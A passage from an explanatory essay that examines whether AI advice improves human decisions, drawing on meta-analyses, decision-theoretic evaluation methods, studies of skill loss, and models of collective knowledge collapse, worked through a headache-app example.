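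Proponents of this argument allow for exceptions. They expect good advice to come late for unprecedented situations, where there is little experience to learn from and no quick way to tell whether the advice was good. Until then, people will have to make unfamiliar decisions quickly, perhaps while AI is changing the world around them. Proponents also think people may keep some decisions for themselves, such as whom to marry, whether to have children and what is ultimately worth valuing. And they expect AI to become good at helping people gain power before it becomes good at helping them choose values they will later endorse, because people seeking power soon find out whether a plan has worked.

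The first premise is hard to dispute for chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. It is harder to extend to other fields. An assistant that knows more medicine than any doctor can tell B the risk of a disability, but it can't work out from medicine alone whether B should rate how bad that disability would be at 150 or 400. The second premise is plausible for missing information and faulty inference. For misvalued outcomes, it holds only if there is a settled answer to what the person would want on reflection and an adviser can find it.

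The third premise is strongest for companies and governments that compete with each other. It is weaker for personal choices, such as whether to stay home with a headache, where nobody loses power to a rival. Competition also rewards whatever helps an organisation to grow, which may not be what its members care about. Even if every company followed perfect advice about growth, they could still crowd out things that all of their employees valued more.

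One reply to the argument is that most people don't have large, long-term goals that they could fail to achieve through error. On this view, people mostly want physical comfort and higher status than their neighbours, and what happens to humanity is largely a side effect. Better advice wouldn't end mistakes about humanity's future, because few people are trying to achieve anything on that scale. It also couldn't help everyone gain status. If ten people with excellent advisers compete for one promotion, nine will lose, even if none of them makes a mistake.

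This reply seems right about status but too sweeping about everything else. A person with a headache can be wrong about a 5% risk whether or not there is a plan for humanity. Even the nine who missed the promotion may have made a mistake, if they gave up years of evenings with their children for it and would say on reflection that the evenings mattered more. An adviser might have helped them see this earlier. The reply is more convincing about countries and other large groups, whose members may have no shared, considered aim that would make a collective decision a mistake.

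### Correcting values unasked

An assistant is paternalistic when it tries, unasked and for someone's own good, to change how much they value an outcome. Most people accept mild paternalism about facts, such as a warning that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol. They are likely to be warier of an assistant that tells them they care too little about their health or too much about their job.

The main argument for giving this advice unasked is that people who misvalue an outcome seldom ask for help. B thinks 150 is how bad the harm is. The hungry shopper doesn't notice the mistake either, but would be glad the next day if someone had talked them out of the second pizza. An assistant that waits for questions about values would mostly help people who already doubt their own.

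Defenders can add that an assistant cannot be neutral. Every reply leaves some considerations out, and in Rahman and colleagues' experiment even a model told not to recommend anything shifted people's priorities. Always accepting the user's valuation isn't neutral either, since agreement made Cheng and colleagues' participants more certain that they were right. If influence is unavoidable, it seems better to use it deliberately for the person's benefit than to let users' ratings shape it.

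This shows that designers are responsible for how their assistants influence people, but not that assistants should try to correct people's values. An assistant that mentions both sides of a conflict has some influence on the user, but the user can resist it much more easily than an assistant that argues for an hour that they should apologise.

The most practical objection is that the assistant often can't tell who is making a mistake. Suppose 100 people know that the risk is 5% and stay home anyway. Some have a considered weight of 400 but are misjudging the harm tonight, so persuading them to go lowers each person's expected loss by 10. The others have thought it through and give the harm a weight of 80, so their expected loss from staying home is only 4, and persuading them to go raises each person's expected loss by 6. Persuading everyone does more good than harm only if more than 37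 of the 100 are making a mistake.

The assistant could instead ask each person a question, such as whether they would feel the same way if they imagined not being able to speak next year. Suppose half of the 100 are misjudging the harm and the question changes no one else's mind. Asking then does better than persuading everyone if it changes the minds of more than 40% of those who are mistaken. It also lets people who know what they want do as they please. But questions can be leading too, and this one would be fairer if the assistant also asked how the person felt about hospitals.

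A further objection is that success is hard to measure. If an assistant persuades people to care more about their careers, they may say a year later that it was right. But they would be judging by the values the assistant gave them, much as new parents may be glad to have had a child partly because parenthood changed what they wanted. The assistant's designers could count millions of satisfied users without having corrected anyone's values. It would help to ask people beforehand what changes they would welcome, and to check whether they still hold their new view after a few weeks without the assistant and a conversation with someone who disagrees.

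These problems are worse with an assistant than with a friend, because an assistant with odd ideas about ambition affects everyone who uses it. Rahman and colleagues review research finding that the values expressed by commercial models resemble those of rich Western countries. An assistant that corrected its users' values could gradually lead users in Lagos or Jakarta to weigh family obligations more like users in California do, and each correction would look like ordinary good advice. The company behind the assistant may also have its own interests, as with the Chinese hospital chatbot that recommended tests freely but warned patients about antibiotics.

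People can avoid some of these problems by asking in advance to be corrected. A smoker who has decided to quit could tell an assistant to argue with them whenever they want a cigarette. The assistant would then be holding them to a standard they had chosen, without having to guess it. But people underestimate cravings when they are calm, so the smoker may have agreed to something harder than they realised. They should be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps after a day's delay so that a craving alone can't end it.

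## Measuring whether decisions improved

People's opinions of an assistant are a poor guide to whether it helps them. The Nigerian health workers said the advice had helped in 95% of visits, but physicians found errors in nearly as many plans after the advice as before it. Comparing decisions made with and without the assistant is better, but the result depends on how we compare them.

Whether we conclude that decisions improved can depend on what we compare them with. The headache user who followed only half of the app's flags did better than someone who always stays home but worse than someone who always goes to hospital. The conclusion can also depend on whose losses we use, whether we judge choices by expected or realised loss, whether we count the effort of using the app, and how long we track the person.

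### The person, the AI or the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and people using the system. To put different tasks on one scale, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

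People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scored higher than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Both results come from the same experiments, so a seller or critic of an AI assistant could quote only the one that supports their case.

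The overall figure of −0.23 combines cases where the AI system was better than people, and people using it fell short of the system by 0.54, with cases where people were better, and the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for several tasks.

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
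| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI system at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. That would explain both rows, but they didn't test it.

The right comparison depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a judge to decide on bail, the court can't use the algorithm alone, so the relevant comparison is between judges' decisions with it and without it. Someone at home with a headache can just follow an app's recommendation, so if the app improves their decisions by less than copying it would, some of its value is lost. Copying is a good policy only if the losses used to produce the app's recommendations are close to the person's own.

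The 2024 figures mostly concern older systems that classify things or make predictions. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the second figure to −0.20.

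The −0.35 estimate rests on much less evidence than the 0.53 estimate. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI system alone, so most researchers studying generative AI could not have found out whether people using the AI did worse than the AI alone. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over unaided people, which might mean that small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The gains were larger where people and AI did different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

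### Values, luck and effort

A designer who assigns a loss of 10 to an evening in hospital will calculate that, for someone who used to stay home, following the app lowers the expected loss from 20 to 4.35. Suppose, though, that the user has a newborn and nobody to leave it with, and that on reflection an evening in hospital is a loss of 100 for them. Following the app sends 235 people in 1,000 to hospital and misses 5 serious cases, so this user's expected loss is (235 × 100 + 5 × 400)/1,000 = 25.5. That is higher than the 20 they would expect from staying home, so following the app makes their decisions worse by their own values.

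Chance can also reverse the result of an evaluation. A group of 20 people with the headache may include no serious cases, and advice to go to hospital will then seem unnecessary. Researchers can avoid this problem in a laboratory, where they set the probabilities themselves and can score each choice by its expected loss.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of a study in which people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. If rain was likely enough to make taking the umbrella the better choice, researchers should not mark someone wrong for taking it on a simulated day that turned out dry.

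Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they have to average actual losses over many people. That is why the Kenyan trial would have needed about 128,000 patients to detect a modest benefit.

Effort also affects whether advice leaves people better off. Suppose the app asks people to record their symptoms every evening, and the effort amounts to a loss of 6 for each sudden headache. Following the flags reduces the loss by 5.65 for someone who would otherwise always go to hospital, so they end up 0.35 worse off. It reduces the loss by 15.65 for someone who would otherwise stay home, so they are still 9.65 better off. Counting effort can also favour advice. The doctor who stopped investigating patients made worse treatment decisions, but the effort spared was worth more than the value those decisions lost.

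### Counted errors and costly errors

Many studies report accuracy, the share of decisions that turned out to be correct. Among 1,000 people with the sudden headache, staying home turns out to be correct for the 950 whose headaches are harmless. Following the app is correct for the 45 serious cases it flags and the 760 harmless ones it doesn't, or 805 in total. Switching from staying home to following the app therefore lowers accuracy from 95% to 80.5%, even though it also lowers the average loss from 20 to 4.35.

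The opposite can happen as well. In an invented set of 1,000 decisions, most errors cost 1 and a few cost 50.

| | Errors costing 1 | Errors costing 50 | All errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 90 | 10 | 100 | 590 |
| With the assistant | 45 | 15 | 60 | 795 |

The assistant cuts the number of errors by 40% and raises their total cost by 35%. This could happen if the assistant is good at catching typing mistakes and people read less carefully as a result.

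A trial would probably need far fewer decisions to detect the fall in errors than the rise in expensive ones. By the formula for trial size used earlier, researchers need about 720 decisions in each group to detect a fall in the error rate from 10% to 6%, but about 7,750 to detect a rise in expensive errors from 1% to 1.5%. A trial with 1,000 decisions in each group would usually find that the assistant reduced errors, but no clear change in the expensive ones.

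People may disagree about how much worse one error is than another, so researchers can report the ratio at which the conclusion changes. Here the assistant prevents 45 minor errors and adds 5 serious ones, so it does harm overall if a serious error is more than nine times as bad as a minor one. A reader who puts the ratio at 5 and one who puts it at 50 can use the same table and reach opposite conclusions.

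Vaccaro and colleagues recommended in 2024 that researchers combine different kinds of error into one measure, weighting each by its expected consequences. They give radiology and bail as examples of fields where rare errors can have extremely serious consequences. In such fields it may be worth keeping a person involved even when the AI system is more accurate on average, provided that the person prevents some of the worst errors. Researchers have to measure whether people do this in each job, because the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not clearly improve with advice.

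### Why a payoff has to come first

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call a choice an error only if the participant had enough information to work out the best choice. That information includes the payoff, which is how much the participant gains or loses from each outcome.

One invented example is a study of whether people rely too much on AI when booking flights. Participants see a flight's details, the AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and the AI's confidence. They lose 50 cents if they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that isn't. The researchers tell them that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how common delays are or exactly what "confidence" means. Even an ideal reasoner could not work out the chance of a delay from this information. So if participants often follow wrong predictions, the researchers can't conclude that the participants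 trusted the AI too much.

Leaving out the payoff causes a similar problem. If a delay and a missed good flight are equally bad, a participant should book whenever the chance of delay is below 50%. When the losses aren't stated, one participant might assume they are equal, while another imagines travelling to a wedding, where a delay would be four times as bad as missing a good flight, and so should book only below 20%. If the chance is 30%, the first will book and the second won't, and neither has made a mistake.

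Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of these gave participants enough information to identify the best choice in at least one version of the experiment. In 25 of the 39, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to reward participants. A randomised study with these problems can still show that AI made people's answers more accurate, but it can't show that people without AI were choosing badly, because they may have had a different goal from the one the researchers scored.

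Real decisions don't come with stated payoffs, so experiments that state them may tell us little about ordinary life. Hullman and colleagues argue that leaving payoffs out brings an experiment no closer to ordinary life, because participants then lack the reasons people normally have to decide carefully, such as wanting to get to a wedding when they book a flight. This is a good defence of laboratory experiments, but it doesn't help with trials of real decisions, where people's aims differ and researchers have to ask about them.

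### Splitting a shortfall

Once the payoff is fixed, researchers can work out how much of a person's shortfall comes from information they didn't take in, and how much from information they took in but used badly. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for experiments in which people make decisions from charts.

The method compares the rational benchmark with a baseline, the result of an ideal reasoner who knows only how common each state of the world is. The difference between them is the value of the information.

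Researchers can work out both figures before recruiting anyone. In an example from the paper, someone decides whether to salt a car park. Salting it needlessly loses 10 points, and leaving it unsalted in a frost loses 100. The chance of frost is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each on a quarter of the days. Without a forecast, the best policy is never to salt, which has an expected loss of 7.96 points. With a forecast, the best policy is to salt on the two riskier kinds of day, which lowers the expected loss to 5.69. If participants receive a dollar for each decision, less a cent for every point they lose, an ideal participant earns an average of 92.0 cents without the forecast and 94.3 cents with it. If participants do badly in this experiment, it may be because they had almost nothing to gain by looking at the forecast.

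The last step uses what participants report. Suppose a new version of the headache app shows red, amber or green.

| Colour | People | Serious cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Amber | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| Green | 600 | 5 | 0.8% |

The threshold for going to hospital is 2.5%, so an ideal reasoner goes when the app shows red or amber and stays home when it shows green. A user might instead treat amber like green, worry only when the app shows red, and even then go to hospital only half the time.

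To measure how much this user learned from the app, researchers imagine an ideal reasoner who can't see the colour and is told only whether the user is worried. The reasoner knows that 30% of worried users are seriously ill, compared with 2.2% of the others (20 out of 900), and so sends the worried users to hospital and keeps the rest at home.

| Who decides | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner without the app | 10 |
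| Ideal reasoner who sees the colour | 6 |
| Ideal reasoner who hears only whether the user is worried | 9 |
| The user | 14.5 |

The user's shortfall from the rational benchmark is 8.5. Of this, 3 (9 − 6) comes from unused information, because the user never distinguished amber from green. The other 5.5 (14.5 − 9) comes from misused information, because the user noticed the red warnings but often stayed home anyway. Wu and colleagues call the first part belief loss and the second optimization loss.

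We can tell that the user learned something from the app because the 9 is below 10. We might miss this from the score alone, since the user still did worse than an ideal reasoner would without the app. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025), participants who bid with the help of a dashboard also did worse than an ideal bidder would without one, whichever chart they saw.

A designer can't tell from the two parts of the shortfall how much each repair would reduce the loss on its own. If the user learned to worry about amber warnings but still acted on only half their worries, their expected loss would fall only from 14.5 to 13. If they learned to act on every worry but still ignored amber warnings, it would fall to 9. The designer should therefore start with the red warnings, perhaps by saying what could happen to someone who stays home.

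The split also depends on detailed answers. If researchers had recorded only whether the user went to hospital, they could not have distinguished a user who wasn't worried from one who was worried but stayed home. And the 5.5 counts as information used badly only if the calculation uses the user's own losses. For the parent with the newborn, staying home after a red warning might be a considered choice at a 19% risk, but not at 30%, where the expected loss is 120 for staying and 100 for going.

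### Following the AI in the right cases

If an AI system has an 80% chance of being right about a question and a person has a 55% chance, following the system is the better choice, even the one time in five when it is wrong. Researchers often say that people rely on AI appropriately if they follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong. By that standard, whether the person chose well depends on luck.

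*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following an AI too often or too seldom from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues applied this method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and co-authors, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI help. Bansal and co-authors had suspected that explanations led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this did little harm. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling these people to trust the AI less would therefore hardly have helped, but showing them which kinds of question it gets wrong might have.

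A re-examination of an experiment on fake hotel reviews showed that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner who considered both the AI's answers and theirs could hardly have beaten the AI alone.

Researchers can use the same approach to find which clues people miss. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) analysed a study in which people judged whether videos were genuine, and then saw a computer model's prediction. Of the available clues, people used a flickering face the least, while the model used it the most. The predictions gave people a better number but did not direct them to the face, and they still left much of this clue's value unused.

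In a later experiment, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people's decisions improved more with an AI model that had more of the information they lacked, and more still when its explanations highlighted that information (*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*).

### After months or years of use

Most of these experiments measure what people do while they have an assistant. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or skill. An assistant could improve every decision a person makes with it and still leave them less able to decide without it.

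*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant did worse on these and gave up more readily, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer. The experiment measured the effect minutes later, so surprise or annoyance at losing the assistant may explain some of it.

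In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after having access to AI help. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Part of that difference could be because people who find puzzles hard probably ask more often. The researchers estimated that how much people kept reasoning for themselves mattered more than how often they asked. They suggest that assistants could give partial hints or wait to help until the user has made an attempt.

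People may also stop checking an assistant's answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from AI. In another, recruiters with a better AI system read job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. By contrast, the Kenyan clinicians who had AI Consult seem to have learned from its warnings, since their notes triggered fewer of them over time.

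The harm from losing a skill depends on how often people have to manage without the assistant. Suppose someone who knows the one-sentence rule about sudden headaches has an expected loss of 10 without the app and 4.35 with it. After a year they have forgotten the rule, and on evenings when the app isn't working they stay home, with an expected loss of 20. They are still better off than if they had never had the app, unless it is unavailable for more than about 36% of their headaches. Few people would be without it that often. For a surgeon who must be able to continue when the software fails, the loss from a single failure may be much larger than in this example.

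Lost skill can also make an assistant look better than it is. At the start, the app saves this person 5.65 per headache. A researcher who tested the same person a year later, with and without the app, would find a saving of 15.65, although the person's decisions with the app were no better than before. To avoid this mistake, researchers need a comparison group of people who never had the assistant.

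Averages may also hide differences between people. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people who start with more skill put in more effort and so become more skilled, while others fall behind. Under some conditions, people eventually split into separate groups by skill. A short study could find that everybody gained and miss this divergence.

### Shared knowledge

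People's learning also benefits others, and comparisons between individuals cannot measure this benefit. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, set out the theory behind the MIT Stone Center's warning about collective knowledge. People who make an effort to learn add a little to what everybody knows, but they don't take this benefit into account. If accurate advice leads them to learn less, each decision may improve while the common stock of knowledge shrinks.

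In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, more accurate advice makes people better off only up to a point. If people cut back on learning readily enough in response, very accurate advice eventually eliminates general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider deliberately making personal advice less precise. Better ways of pooling what people have learned always help in the model.

People ask and answer fewer questions on the programming site Stack Overflow now that they can ask a chatbot, and reading and writing on Wikipedia have declined in the subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These are signs that people contribute less in public, but they don't show that people know less, since some of the missing questions may have been ones Stack Overflow had already answered many times.

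*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the theory on several grounds. The result depends on how far people cut back on learning when advice improves, which nobody has measured. The logic-puzzle experiment shows that people ask for more help when it is cheaper, but it doesn't measure what a profession learns over ten years. The theory also assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI produces some, and general knowledge then shrinks without disappearing. Their result would not hold if AI could fully replace what people contribute. The critique also calls the proposed remedy politically infeasible. It would mean giving someone with a headache vague advice so that other people keep learning, which would be hard to justify to that person.

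How companies update their systems may matter too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people who also learn from them. In the model, when such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems trained on a particular subject or community also do better in the model than a single system for everyone.

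An ordinary randomised trial would miss a loss of shared knowledge even if it ran for years. If an assistant's users stop answering questions in public, people in the comparison group have fewer answers to find, so both groups' decisions get worse and the difference between them may not change. Researchers would have to compare whole communities that adopted assistants at different times, and test what people in them can still work out for themselves.
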